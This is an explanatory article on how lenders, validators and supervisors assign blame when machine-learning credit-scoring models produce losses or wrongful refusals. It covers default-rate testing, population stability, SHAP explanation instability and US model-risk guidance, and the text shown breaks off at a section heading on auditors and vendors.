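# Who is blamed when AI-assisted credit decisions go bad

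## How do lenders use machine-learning models, and what can go wrong?

Lenders use credit models to decide who gets a loan, how large it is and what it costs. A credit model is a statistical or machine-learning system that estimates how likely a borrower is to default, or that recommends loan terms. Statistical scoring of consumer borrowers goes back to 1941. In machine learning, a newer approach, a program searches past loan records for patterns with much less direction from an analyst. Generative AI, the kind that writes text, plays little part in banks' loan approvals, according to *Framework for Managing Machine Learning Models in Consumer Credit Underwriting* (2026). The US nonprofit research centre FinRegLab drew up the framework in discussions with Citibank, JP Morgan Chase and other lenders.

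When FinRegLab (2023) surveyed the field, machine-learning models were already deciding credit applications from hundreds of thousands of US consumers and small-business owners every week. Lenders use these models mainly for their accuracy. In FinRegLab's simulations, machine learning raised approval rates by up to 4% at the risk thresholds mainstream lenders tend to use. At 2023 volumes, that would mean roughly two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages.

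### One application, from data to decision

Suppose someone asks a bank for a $20,000 personal loan. The bank takes income and employment details from the application form and buys a report from a credit bureau, a company that collects repayment records from lenders. The report covers past payments, the share of available credit in use (utilisation), the age and mix of the accounts, and recent applications for credit. The bank may use separate models to detect fraud or estimate income.

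Errors can enter at this first step. Some lenders have not reported their customers' credit limits to the bureaus. A scoring model may then use the highest balance ever drawn in place of the missing limit, as the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, explained in *Scoring and Modeling* (2007), a chapter of its manual for credit card examiners. This makes utilisation look higher than it is and lowers the score through no fault of the borrower.

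A credit model uses the inputs to compute a score or a probability of default (PD), the estimated chance that the borrower stops paying within a set period. A score only ranks borrowers. To turn a score into a PD, the bank has to calibrate the model by matching each score to the default rate that actually follows it. In an example from the FDIC manual, a credit bureau's chart shows one bad account in 20 at a given score, but the bank's own customers at that score produce five in 20. A bank that relied on such a chart could rank its borrowers well and still set every PD far too low.

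The bank's policy then sets a cut-off, the score or probability of default at which it switches from approval to refusal. In an illustration from FinRegLab, a lender approves everyone with a score of 700 or more, refuses everyone below 600, and sends the cases in between for further analysis. Managers choose these cut-offs by weighing the revenue from extra approvals against the extra defaults. A bank that wants to grow can lower its score cut-off and accept heavier losses without changing the model, so a rise in defaults does not by itself prove that the model was wrong.

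Lenders also use scores to help set interest rates and loan sizes. FinRegLab gives the example of a mortgage that costs 6% for a borrower who scores 760 and 6.7% for one who scores 660. When a model underestimates a borrower's probability of default, the bank therefore lends to someone it would have refused and also charges that person too little.

For cases in the middle band, the model's output is only a recommendation, and a member of staff decides. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from Germany's Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG), describes a typical arrangement in which the bank's system shows a green, yellow or red light. Front-desk staff are not allowed to change a clear green or red result, and a risk analyst makes the final decision on yellow ones. One adviser told the researchers about parents on parental leave who seemed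 to have no chance of a mortgage until a caseworker said to process their application manually. Most of the systems in use relied on fixed if-then rules rather than machine learning, but some employees did not know which kind they were working with. HIIG sees a risk that staff who don't know may accept recommendations uncritically or distrust them too much.

Liu (2020), in *Assessing Human Information Processing in Lending Decisions*, studied a large Chinese lender to small businesses that assigned borrowers to loan officers at random. The officers saw all the coded data and could also telephone borrowers. Liu trained a model on some of the loans and tested it on the rest. Shifting larger loans to the borrowers the model rated as safer would have raised profit by at least 38%. The model found 147 variables with strong predictive power, whereas individual officers relied on between 25 and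 56. Yet the part of the officers' decisions that the coded data could not explain also predicted repayment, which Liu attributes to what they learned outside the data, for instance by telephone. This suggests that officers add value by finding information the model lacks, but are worse than the model at analysing the coded data.

An override occurs when a loan officer goes against the model's recommendation. A low-side override approves an applicant who falls short of the cut-off, and a high-side override rejects one who meets it. The FDIC warned its examiners that a bank with many overrides might as well have no cut-off, and that overrides also make it harder to check later whether the model worked.

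Often no loan officer is involved. Upstart, a US company whose machine-learning model is used by more than 100 banks and credit unions, reports that over 90% of its loans are fully automated, with no human intervention on its side. The lending banks still influence decisions because, as the rating agency KBRA notes, they use the platform to make loans according to their own underwriting standards.

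Finally, the bank pays out the money and books the loan (records it as an asset). It takes much longer to find out whether the decision was a good one. FICO scores, the best-known US credit scores, rank people by their risk of serious delinquency over the following 24 months. By the time the bank knows how a batch of loans has performed, the economy may have changed and the people who approved the loans may have moved to other jobs.

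### Scorecards and machine-learning models

The traditional credit model is the scorecard, which *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026) describes as still the standard in regulated retail lending. A scorecard divides each borrower characteristic, such as credit utilisation, into a few categories and gives each category a fixed number of points. The borrower's score is the sum of these points. Modellers usually derive the points from logistic regression, a formula that adds up the separate effect of each input on the odds of default.

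A scorecard is limited because its points are fixed. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026) point out in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* that 85% utilisation gets the same points in a fifteen-year file with no missed payment as in a two-year file with recent arrears. Modellers can build separate scorecards for different groups of borrowers, but most such systems have fewer than a dozen groups.

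Gradient-boosted trees, a common machine-learning method in lending, remove the restriction. A decision tree sorts borrowers by a series of tests (is utilisation above 60%? has the borrower missed a payment this year?) and gives each resulting group a value. The program fits a second tree to the errors of the first, a third to the errors that remain, and so on through hundreds or thousands of trees, then adds up the values. Since a test on utilisation can follow a test on payment history, the same 85% utilisation can matter a lot for one borrower and hardly at all for another, which analysts call an interaction between inputs. In FinRegLab's example, a missed payment on a rarely used card may be a much weaker sign of trouble than one on a card in constant use.

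This flexibility makes the models' decisions harder to explain. US law requires lenders to tell refused applicants the principal reasons. With a scorecard, staff can look up where the applicant lost points. Boosted trees have no such table, and the reasons can depend heavily on which group the lender compares the applicant with. In a simulation, Sudjianto and Burakov considered an applicant with a recent serious delinquency and utilisation of 53%. When they compared the applicant with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency was the largest reason for the low score. When they used the same model to compare the same applicant with passing applicants who had similar delinquency histories and an average utilisation of 27%, the largest reason was the use of revolving credit.

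A second complication is that an input can pull a score down without telling the lender much that is new. Sudjianto and Burakov measure the new information with what they call conditional weight of evidence:

ln(odds of default given the whole file) − ln(odds of default given the file without that item)

Suppose one in ten people with otherwise identical files defaults, and the applicant's card balances and limits double that estimate to one in five. The odds of default were one to nine and are now one to four, which is 2.25 times as high. The conditional weight of evidence is the natural logarithm of 2.25, about 0.81, and it measures how much card use adds to what the rest of the file shows. It may be close to zero when late payments and recent credit applications already indicate financial stress, even if the model lowers the applicant's score a lot for card use. A bank therefore needs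 one calculation to learn whether an input is informative and another to tell applicants why it rejected them.

In bank lending, developers train a machine-learning model on a fixed set of past loans, and the model usually stays the same until they retrain it on newer data and release an update. Some banks allow limited refits without repeating the full checks that a new model would face. Retraining matters because of overfitting and drift. An overfitted model has matched accidental quirks of its training data and does worse on new borrowers. Drift happens when the economy or the mix of applicants moves away from what the training data showed. Scorecards have both problems too, but a method that fits its data more closely needs more careful testing. Some banks start cautiously, using machine learning only for a "second look" at people the scorecard has refused. The new model then cannot reject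 anyone the scorecard has approved, even if the loan is a bad one.

### Who touches the model

Several people have influenced the outcome by the time a loan defaults. Banks commonly sort them into three lines of defence: business staff who use models, risk-control staff who test them, and internal auditors who check the work of both. FinRegLab also follows this scheme.

| Who | What they do | How they can fail |
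|---|---|---|
| Developer, in-house or at a vendor | Picks the data, inputs and method; trains the model | Unrepresentative data, coding errors, overfitting |
| Model owner | Answers inside the bank for the model's use and performance | Uses the model on the wrong kind of loan; ignores rising defaults |
| Loan officer | Decides the cases that the policy refers to staff | Waves through a bad recommendation; makes a bad override |
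| Validator | Tests a model that someone else built | Misses a weakness, or finds it and lets it drop |
| Internal auditor | Checks whether the bank's controls on models work | Accepts controls that exist only on paper |
| Board | Sets how much risk the bank will take | Pushes for growth beyond what the model can support |

Validating a model can be harder when an outside vendor supplies the model, the score or the data behind it. Some vendors hand over detailed test results, but others withhold most of the workings as trade secrets, so the bank's validator has to judge the model from the outside. The bank is responsible for complying with federal law in either case.

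The table contains two kinds of failure. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), the former US standard, attributed model risk (the chance of harm from decisions based on wrong or misused model output) mainly to errors in the model itself and to incorrect use. Its replacement, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), keeps the point that an accurate model can be dangerous if it is misused. A developer may be at fault for an error in the model, but the model owner or the managers who set the policy are more likely to be responsible for misuse.

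### Two kinds of bad result

The first kind is a loss for the lender. Take a bank that makes 10,000 personal loans of $20,000 each, $200 million in all, using a vendor's credit model. The model predicts that 4% of the borrowers will default. The bank expects to lose 60% of each defaulted loan, or $12,000, once it has collected what it can. (For simplicity, each borrower still owes the full $20,000 at default.)

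| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Default rate | 4% | 7% |
| Defaults | 400 | 700 |
| Loss | $4.8 million | $8.4 million |
| Loss as a share of the money lent | 2.4% | 4.2% |

The first $4.8 million is an ordinary cost of lending, which the bank can build into the interest rate. The dispute is over how much of the other $3.6 million came from the model, the cut-off, the staff or the economy.

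Forecasts do miss in practice. In its *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a quarterly report to US investors, Upstart forecast that the personal loans it made in five quarters of 2023 and 2024, excluding very small loans, would return less than it had targeted when it made them. Loans can miss a target without losing money, and the report does not attribute the shortfall to the model alone.

The second kind of bad result harms applicants. A model can lead a lender to refuse people who would have repaid, to charge them too much, or to lend to people who cannot afford the debt. It can also disadvantage people by race or sex, which US law forbids in credit decisions, or lead the lender to give applicants the wrong reasons for a refusal. Mistaken refusals are much harder to detect than defaults, because a lender normally sees repayment only on the loans it made and so cannot tell which refused applicants would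 have repaid. Developers try to fill this gap with reject inference, an educated guess about how refused applicants would have behaved.

Even at a 7% default rate, 9,300 of the 10,000 borrowers in the example keep paying. If the bank reacts to the defaults by tightening its cut-off, it will avoid some of them but also turn away many people who would have repaid.

Different rules also apply to the two results. The 2026 guidance defines model risk as the potential for adverse *financial* consequences, whereas the 2011 text covered adverse consequences in general, including damage to a bank's reputation. Applicants wrongly refused credit because of a model must rely mainly on consumer-credit law.

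### Three forms of blame

Legal liability is a duty to pay or to suffer a penalty. It may come from a court judgment, a regulator's order or a contract, and it can fall on the bank, an individual or the vendor. Supervisory criticism comes from bank examiners. In the United States, they usually issue it formally as a matter requiring attention (MRA), a written demand that the bank correct a stated weakness. An MRA takes effort to resolve and hurts the bank's standing, but it is not a fine. Employers can discipline staff by withholding bonuses, demoting them or dismissing them, often without showing that anyone broke a law.

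The Federal Reserve and other US regulators wrote in their 2026 guidance that failure to follow it will not in itself bring supervisory criticism. They may still act against violations of law and against "unsafe or unsound practices", the legal ground for proceeding against imprudent conduct.

In the example, the $3.6 million shortfall breaks no law on its own. Examiners could still object if the bank watched defaults climb past 4% for a year without changing the cut-off. The vendor might owe the bank money, depending on the contract. The head of personal lending could lose a bonus long before anyone knows whether the model was at fault.

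## How can a lender tell what caused the losses?

In the example, 7% of borrowers defaulted against a forecast of 4%. Default rates vary from year to year even when a model is right, so the bank first has to work out how far chance alone could push the rate above the forecast. It can then look for other causes, such as a new type of borrower or loan officers who overrode the model.

### How unusual is 7%?

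Suppose first that borrowers default independently, like separate tosses of a weighted coin. If n borrowers each have a probability of default p, the standard error (the typical size of a chance miss) is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

For 10,000 borrowers and p = 4%, the standard error is 0.196 percentage points. The actual rate missed the forecast by 3 points, or about 15 standard errors. A miss that large would practically never happen by chance, so on this assumption the forecast was wrong.

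In reality, when unemployment rises, thousands of borrowers run into trouble together, and making more loans does not average this away. Banks commonly allow for it with the one-factor model of the mathematician Oldrich Vasicek, which also underlies the international rules on bank capital. In this model, a borrower defaults when the sum of two random influences falls too low. One is the state of the economy, X, which all borrowers share, and the other is the borrower's own luck. The correlation ρ sets the weight of the shared part. For a large pool of similar loans,

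default rate = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ · X) / √(1 − ρ) )

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. X has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and negative values are bad years. The formula also runs backwards. *Generalized Impulse Responses of Portfolio Default Probabilities* (2026) uses it to recover the state of the economy from an observed default rate d:

X = ( Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(d) ) / √ρ

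With p = 4%, d = 7% and a correlation of 5%, X = (−1.7507 + 0.9747 × 1.4758) / 0.2236, or about −1.40. A year at least that bad has an 8% probability, so it should happen about once in twelve years. A d of 7% is therefore fairly ordinary if borrowers share a common risk, but impossible if they don't.

In *A traffic lights approach to PD validation* (2003), written at Germany's central bank, Tasche turned this into a test and suggested using a 5% correlation for Germany. If the forecast is correct, the default rate has only a 5% chance of reaching or exceeding the yellow threshold and a 0.1% chance of reaching or exceeding the red one. In the example, yellow starts at about 7.8% and red at about 13.8%, so a rate of 7% is still green. If defaults were independent, red would start at 4.6%. Even in the yellow zone, Tasche wrote, nobody can be certain that the portfolio manager is responsible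 for the miss.

However, the test is lenient. If the borrowers' true probability of default had been 7% all along, an ordinary year would produce a default rate near 7% and the light would still be green. All the loans made in one year share a single draw of X, so a bank learns more from a second year than from another 10,000 loans. If the forecast were correct and the two years were unrelated, the chance of defaults reaching 7% in both would be about one in 150.

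The conclusion also depends on the assumed correlation. At 2%, the example is a one-in-fifty year, and at 10% it is closer to one in seven. *A stochastic correlation extension of the Vasicek credit risk model* (2026) describes the choice of correlation as a material source of model risk in its own right and cites evidence that correlations rise in downturns. Anyone who defends a credit model by pointing to correlated defaults has to justify the correlation too, for example by checking the implied X against other evidence. If the economy was 1.4 standard deviations below normal, unemployment and other lenders' losses should have been unusually high.

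### Back-testing and ranking

Back-testing compares a model's forecasts with what borrowers went on to do, and US supervisors' guidance describes it as part of checking a model. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a lender that takes on 100 customers with an average 12-month probability of default of 5%. The lender should see about five defaults, but it has to wait the full 12 months to find out. On longer loans, an early back-test can make a bad model look accurate. On the car loans that Jansen, Shams and Nguyen studied in *Rise of the Machines*, the risk of default started low and climbed until about 24 months after the loan was made.

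A bank should also test how well the model ranks borrowers by risk, separately from whether its default forecasts are too high or too low overall. Analysts often measure ranking by the AUROC, the chance that the model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. If defaults rise in every score band but the ranking holds, the likelier explanations are a worse economy or a probability of default set too low from the start. If the ranking collapses, the patterns the model learned no longer fit the borrowers.

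In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction* (2026), Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues used public data from LendingClub, a US online lender, to train three kinds of model on loans from 2013. They tested the models on loans from 2016, by which time the default rate had risen from 15.6% to 23.3%. The models ranked loans by risk about as well as they had on held-out 2013 loans, with an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.66, but their predicted probabilities were off by 7 to 8 percentage points on average. Shifting every prediction by the same amount on the log-odds scale, so that the average matched the true 2016 rate, removed 64% to 93% of this error.

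Shoeibi and colleagues could not tell from their diagnosis whether borrowers had become riskier or the 2016 sample held too many loans that had gone bad early. The published data contained only loans that had already been repaid or had defaulted, and did not give their length. The researchers concluded that diagnosing the problem and identifying its cause are separate questions. A bank has the loan dates in its own files, so it can do better if it compares loans of the same age.

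### Have the borrowers changed?

Since defaults take so long to appear, banks also watch whether new borrowers resemble the ones in the training data. Their standard measure is the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts borrowers into groups, takes each group's share when the model was built (q) and now (P), and adds up

PSI = Σ (P − q) × ln(P / q)

Say that the bank in the example used its model, built mostly on people with permanent jobs, to start lending to the self-employed.

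| Type of work | Share in training data | Share of new loans | Contribution to PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 75% | 60% | 0.033 |
| Temporary contract | 15% | 12% | 0.007 |
| Self-employed | 5% | 20% | 0.208 |
| Retired | 5% | 8% | 0.014 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.262 |

By the usual rule of thumb, an index below 0.1 means no substantial change and 0.25 or more means a substantial one. At 0.26 the bank should investigate, and the table shows where to start.

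du Pisanie and colleagues list several things the index cannot do. It does not measure the effect of a change on defaults, so an influx of very safe retired borrowers could produce the same 0.26. It cannot tell a change in the borrowers from a change in the measurement. If a new lender screens the whole population for a marketing campaign, every credit file gains an enquiry and everyone looks a little riskier. A recession can leave the mix of borrowers untouched, and the index with it, while defaults climb. The index also becomes infinite if a group was missing from the training data altogether, which is exactly when a bank would most want a warning.

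The thresholds don't adjust for sample size or the number of groups. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) replaces them with a statistical test and warns that a very small group can dominate the index and set off false alarms. In the real loan data behind *CredWise* (2026), a prototype system for assessing credit risk, the index for credit utilisation reached 0.33 in 2018, above the thresholds. The paper adds that the index alone doesn't explain the change or prove that the model had got worse.

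### Benchmarks and overrides

A lender can compare the model with a benchmark that faced the same conditions, such as another lender's loans or a second model that scores the same applicants. If comparable lenders saw defaults rise by one point over the same months, the bank can reasonably attribute about one point of its own rise to the economy. If a simple scorecard would have forecast a 6% default rate where the vendor's model forecast 4%, the vendor's model is more likely to be at fault.

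Jansen and colleagues had an unusually good benchmark, because a machine and human underwriters made car loans for the same lender over the same period. About 23% of the 141,000 loans defaulted, but that rate alone is little help in judging the machine or the humans. The machine's loans defaulted 1.6 percentage points less often than the humans', and 2.1 points less often after the researchers adjusted for differences in borrowers, loans and cars. The economy cannot explain the gap, because it was the same for both groups. Few banks run such a comparison, and comparing results with other lenders is less reliable. Other lenders may serve different customers, or they may have bought the same vendor's model, in which case they share its errors and the resulting losses look like a downturn.

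A bank can use override analysis to check whether its staff improved on the model. It compares the default rate on low-side overrides, where staff approved applicants the model would have rejected, with the rate the model predicted. Suppose loan officers approved 500 such applicants with an average predicted probability of default of 14%, and 15% defaulted. The model was about right, and the officers' reasons for overriding it were not good enough. If only 5% had defaulted, the officers would have had useful information that the model lacked. The bank can't do this analysis for high-side overrides, where staff refused applicants the model would have approved, because refused applicants leave no repayment record.

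### The applicants who never got a loan

Every test described so far has the same gap, because a lender can't see whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications to LendingClub in 2012 that ended in refusal or in a loan whose outcome is known. Of these, 53,367 became loans, and 8,644 of those loans defaulted. LendingClub refused the other 337,277, or 86%, so nobody knows how many of them would have defaulted. It made no loans to the 180,903 applicants who scored below 660, so its records contain no evidence on whether that cut-off was in the right place.

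One form of reject inference estimates how refused applicants would have behaved by using a characteristic that predicts repayment but played no part in the lender's decision. Any link between that characteristic and approval must then come through repayment, which makes the estimate possible. In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker (2026) reanalysed a German bank's data that he and co-authors had studied this way in 2013. The bank had received 9,780 applications and accepted 4,000, of which 169 defaulted. The 2013 study used the number of months applicants had lived at their current address. Bücker found that this gave almost no information about repayment, scoring 0.33 on a test where 10 is the usual minimum.

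None of the bank's other 12 characteristics would have worked either, nor would any of six in 1.8 million LendingClub applications from 2014. This is because lenders choose applicants on the characteristics that predict repayment, so a useful predictor has nearly always influenced the decision. Without further assumptions, the default rate among all applicants in the German data could be anywhere from 1.7%, if every refused applicant would have repaid, to 61%, if none would have.

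Some lenders check their refusals by scoring the refused applicants with their own model. *AI-BAAM* (2025), a study of small-business lending in Malaysia, did this for 264 refused firms. The model rated 97% of them as high risk, and the study concluded that the refusals were not arbitrary. But the model had learned only from approved firms, so the result shows that its ratings match the lender's past decisions, not that those decisions were right. A lender can test its refusals by approving a small random sample of applicants below its cut-off and accepting the losses. Low-side overrides, where officers approve applicants below the cut-off, can't replace this test because officers don't choose those applicants at random.

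The evidence for assigning blame is lopsided, because an officer who turns away good customers or a model owner who sets the cut-off too high leaves no record of the mistake.

### Splitting the $3.6 million

With some assumptions, the bank can now use the tests to divide up its excess loss. Suppose 2,000 of the loans went to self-employed borrowers and a separate 500 were low-side overrides. In forecasting 4%, the bank had assumed that the self-employed would default at the same rate as other borrowers and that staff would follow the cut-off.

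| Group | Loans | Forecast defaults | Actual defaults | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual borrowers, cut-off followed | 7,500 | 300 | 375 | 5% |
| Self-employed borrowers | 2,000 | 80 | 250 | 12.5% |
| Low-side overrides | 500 | 20 | 75 | 15% |
| All | 10,000 | 400 | 700 | 7% |

Assume also that defaults at comparable lenders ran one percentage point above forecast. The bank would then have had 100 extra defaults across its portfolio even if it had done nothing wrong. Subtracting one percentage point from each group's excess default rate leaves no excess among the usual borrowers, 150 extra defaults among the self-employed and 50 among the overrides. At $12,000 per default, the losses split as follows.

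| Cause | Points of the default rate | Loss | Whom it points to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | 1.0 | $1.2 million | Nobody for the downturn; the board and senior managers if they left no margin for a bad year |
| Model used on a new kind of borrower | 1.5 | $1.8 million | The model owner and the managers who opened the new line; the validator, if nobody tested the model on the self-employed; the vendor, if it recommended this use |
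| Overrides | 0.5 | $0.6 million | The loan officers, and the managers who let so many exceptions through |

The largest share is a case of misuse rather than of an error in the model.

All of this depends on the benchmark. The next table keeps the bank's own figures fixed and changes only what happened at comparable lenders.

| Share of the loss | Other lenders on forecast | 1 point above | 2 points above |
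|---|---|---|---|
| Economy | $0 | $1.2 million | $2.4 million |
| Usual borrowers | $0.9 million | $0 | −$0.9 million |
| Self-employed borrowers | $2.04 million | $1.8 million | $1.56 million |
| Overrides | $0.66 million | $0.6 million | $0.54 million |

If other lenders' loans performed as forecast, the bank has a $0.9 million loss on ordinary customers that neither the economy nor misuse explains, and the developer and validator need to account for it. If other lenders did two points worse than forecast, the model did better than the market on those same customers. Each party to a dispute therefore has a reason to argue for a particular benchmark. The bank could also calculate what it would have saved by never lending to the self-employed. It would have avoided all 250 of their defaults, which cost $3 million, but lost the interest from the 1,750 who paid.

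The order of the steps matters too. In *A Counterfactual Diagnostic Framework for Explaining KS Deterioration*, Wang (2026), a model validator at Citigroup writing in a personal capacity, sets out a fixed sequence for investigating a fall in a model's ranking power. The paper measures that power by the KS statistic, the widest gap between the score distributions of good and bad borrowers. The analyst first checks whether the fall could be chance, then removes the effect of products the bank has added or dropped and of changes in the mix of the rest. Next, the analyst reweights the old borrowers to resemble the new ones and recalculates the old KS. Any remaining decline counts as evidence against the model.

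Wang tested the first three steps on simulated data. In one simulation, the share of high-risk borrowers rose from 35% to 75% and the KS fell from 51.3% to 21.5%. Reweighting the old borrowers gave a KS of 20.7%, so the change in borrowers explained nearly all of the fall. In another, the borrowers stayed the same but the scores separated them less well, and the KS fell from 74.6% to 27.3%. Reweighting gave 75.4%, close to the original KS, and the method correctly identified the model as the cause.

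The sequence favors the model, since it attributes to the model only what the other causes don't explain. That is reasonable for deciding whether to rebuild a model. For assigning blame, a change in the borrowers is only a partial explanation, because somebody at the bank chose to lend to them. The method would also miss much of the loss in the example, because the KS is barely affected by a downturn that raises everyone's risk in proportion or by a forecast that was too low from the start.

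Dates help a lender identify the cause when the statistics are inconclusive. If the bank made the 2,000 loans to self-employed people evenly over a calendar year, and the stability index passed 0.25 at the end of June, half of those loans came after the warning. About $0.9 million of the $1.8 million then seems attributable to whoever received the warning and carried on.

### Can an explanation prove fault?

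A bank that uses a machine-learning model can also use software to explain individual decisions. The best-known method, SHAP, divides a prediction among the inputs. It starts with the model's average prediction for a background sample of other applicants, then replaces their data with this applicant's, one input at a time. It records how much each replacement changes the prediction and averages the results over the possible orders. Trying every combination takes too long when there are many inputs, so common versions of SHAP use random samples.

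As a result, a SHAP explanation can change even when the model and the borrower stay the same. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran sampling versions of SHAP five times on the same models and the same people. With a neural network and a credit dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs disagreed about the most important input in 42.9% of comparisons. A better sampling method reduced this to 32%. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the top input stayed the same about 96% of the time, but for one applicant whom the model confidently refused, two runs gave top-three lists with no inputs in common. Condensing the background sample into a few typical applicants made the runs agree with each other, but often moved them away from the result for the full data. Hwang and colleagues advise against treating a single run as authoritative.

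Retraining a model can also change how its inputs rank in importance. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, trained 100 boosted-tree models on the same 30,000 Taiwanese credit card accounts, changing only the random starting point. The models were almost equally accurate, and the credit limit ranked first in 96 of them. But one input of middling importance held 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st out of 79. A bank that retrains its model every few months could therefore blame a loss on an input that hardly mattered in the version that approved the loan.

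Even a stable SHAP explanation shows only how the model calculates a score, not what makes people default. In Sudjianto and Burakov's simulation, past delinquencies counted for more in refused applicants' scores than the evidence on default warranted (0.85 against 0.62 on the log-odds scale), and instalment loans counted for less (0.03 against 0.12). Explanations can also stay stable when the inputs shift. In the *CredWise* data, the ranking of inputs was almost identical in 2017 and 2018, even though the stability index for utilisation passed the danger threshold.

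*Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that after-the-fact explanations cannot support a real challenge to a decision, because they have no formal tie to the process that produced it. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) conjectures that such explanations can be useful for every applicant only if the model is simple. If that is right, they can fail for complex models, where a court or an examiner would need them most.

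This probably overstates the case for lending, where the disputed point is often narrow. In the earlier example, a missing limit in the credit file made a borrower's utilisation look too high. The bank can enter the correct limit into the model and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. The result doesn't depend on how SHAP divides the score among the inputs, and it is the same each time. The test works only if the bank has kept the exact version of the model, the applicant's data and the cut-off used on the day of the decision.

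*Beyond Explanation* (2026) surveys 168 legal cases in 19 jurisdictions, on subjects including credit, housing and employment, and argues that an explanation of a decision is different from the evidence needed to contest it. An applicant told they were refused for "insufficient credit history" still cannot show that the decision was wrong. In the cases surveyed, people needed access to evidence to challenge a decision successfully, but access did not guarantee success, because the outcome also depended on the rules about who is liable. The bank faces a similar limit. SHAP might show that the model gave too much weight to high incomes among self-employed applicants, but the bank would need emails, validation reports and committee minutes to find out who decided to use the model on these applicants.

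## What do US supervisors expect of the people who build, use and check a model?

The bank in the example needs records, such as an approval, a validation report or a warning that someone ignored, to find out who decided to use its model on self-employed borrowers. For fifteen years, US supervisors' *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) set out in some detail which records banks should keep and who should write them. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued the guidance, and the FDIC adopted the same text in 2017. Bankers call it SR 11-7, after the number of the Federal Reserve letter that carried it.

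On 17 April 2026 the three agencies withdrew SR 11-7 and issued a much shorter text, SR 26-2. SR 11-7 still matters because banks built and checked their models under it, and loans made before the change will keep defaulting for years. Both texts are supervisory guidance, which describes what a regulator considers good practice but is not itself an enforceable rule.

### Developers, users and owners under SR 11-7

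The regulators asked developers to begin by stating the model's purpose clearly and to show that their data suited it. If the data did not represent the bank's own borrowers, developers should track the mismatch so that users would know about it. They should test the model on each product the bank planned to use it for, including under unusual conditions, and document it well enough for someone unfamiliar with it to understand how it worked. In the example, a developer who recorded that the training data contained few self-employed borrowers had done what the regulators asked, but one who left this out would share the blame for what followed.

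Lending managers and loan officers see how a model performs in practice, so the regulators valued their criticism but saw limits to it. Users tend to question whatever affects their own measured results or pay, and to ignore the rest. They are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. They may also assume that a model carries little risk because its decisions seem to have worked out well.

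In lending, this bias makes users worst at catching the errors that cost the bank money. If a model sets the probability of default too high for self-employed applicants, the manager of that business loses customers and complains within weeks. If the model sets it too low, the manager beats the sales target, and the defaults arrive a year or two later. The regulators advised banks to also seek criticism from people outside the business line.

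They also expected banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons for them and track how the overridden decisions turned out. They treated overrides mainly as evidence about the model. If staff overrode it often, or their overrides consistently improved on its decisions, the model probably needed rebuilding. In the example, loans approved through low-side overrides defaulted so often that the overrides are evidence against the staff instead. A bank that tracked overrides would have learned this from its own files, and its managers could hardly have claimed not to know.

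The model owner had the heaviest individual duty, which the regulators described as "ultimate accountability for model use and performance" within the bank's policies. Owners had to make sure that their models had passed validation and approval, tell the bank promptly about new or changed models, and give validators the information they needed. Business units were responsible for the model risk that came with their own strategies. An owner who let the bank lend to the self-employed without telling the validators would therefore bear much of the blame for the $1.8 million loss on those loans. Telling the validators and getting their approval would give the owner a far better defence.

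### Validators and effective challenge

SR 11-7 was based on effective challenge, which means criticism of a model by competent, objective people with enough standing to get it changed. The regulators thought this depended on incentives, competence and influence.

Validators have better incentives when they work apart from the developers and when their pay depends on the quality of their reviews. They need technical skill and familiarity with the kind of lending the model supports. Their influence comes from formal authority, rank and the backing of senior managers. The regulators suggested looking for cases where the bank had changed a model, or how it used one, because of what validators found.

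These conditions help separate a validator's failure from a failure higher up. If the validator in the example never noticed the shortage of self-employed borrowers in the training data, the mistake is the validator's, though managers share the blame if they gave the job to someone without the right skills. If the validator wrote a clear warning and the head of personal lending dismissed it, the fault lies with the head of lending and with the senior managers who gave validators so little influence. A record of earlier warnings that changed nothing would support that conclusion.

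Validators generally had to be people who neither built nor used the model and had no stake in whether it was judged valid. Developers and users could still do some of the testing, as long as an independent party reviewed it critically and did further checks.

The regulators wanted most of this done before a model went into use. If validators found serious weaknesses, the bank should keep the model out of use or restrict it tightly until it had fixed them. A bank with too little data for a proper validation could still go ahead, but it should record the problem, tell senior managers and add other safeguards. The regulators singled out using an existing model for a new purpose as one such case. They also wanted risk-control staff to have the power to restrict a model. If those staff granted a temporary exception, they should attach deadlines and limits to it.

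In the example, if risk-control staff had capped lending to the self-employed at 200 loans until the first results came in, the excess loss on that group would have been about $180,000 instead of $1.8 million.

Validators had to review a model's design and, after its launch, monitor its use and compare its forecasts with outcomes. The regulators also asked for early-warning measures for models with long forecast horizons. They thought continued validation was especially useful in good times, when estimates of losses can become too optimistic.

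Banks also had to review each model at least once a year, though the review could simply confirm that earlier validation still held. In the example, the stability index passed the danger threshold at the end of June. A bank that held its yearly review in December would have met the minimum and still made 1,000 more loans to self-employed people. But the regulators wanted more frequent reviews where circumstances warranted them, so an owner who had seen the June figure could not have used the yearly schedule as an excuse.

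### Auditors, directors and vendors

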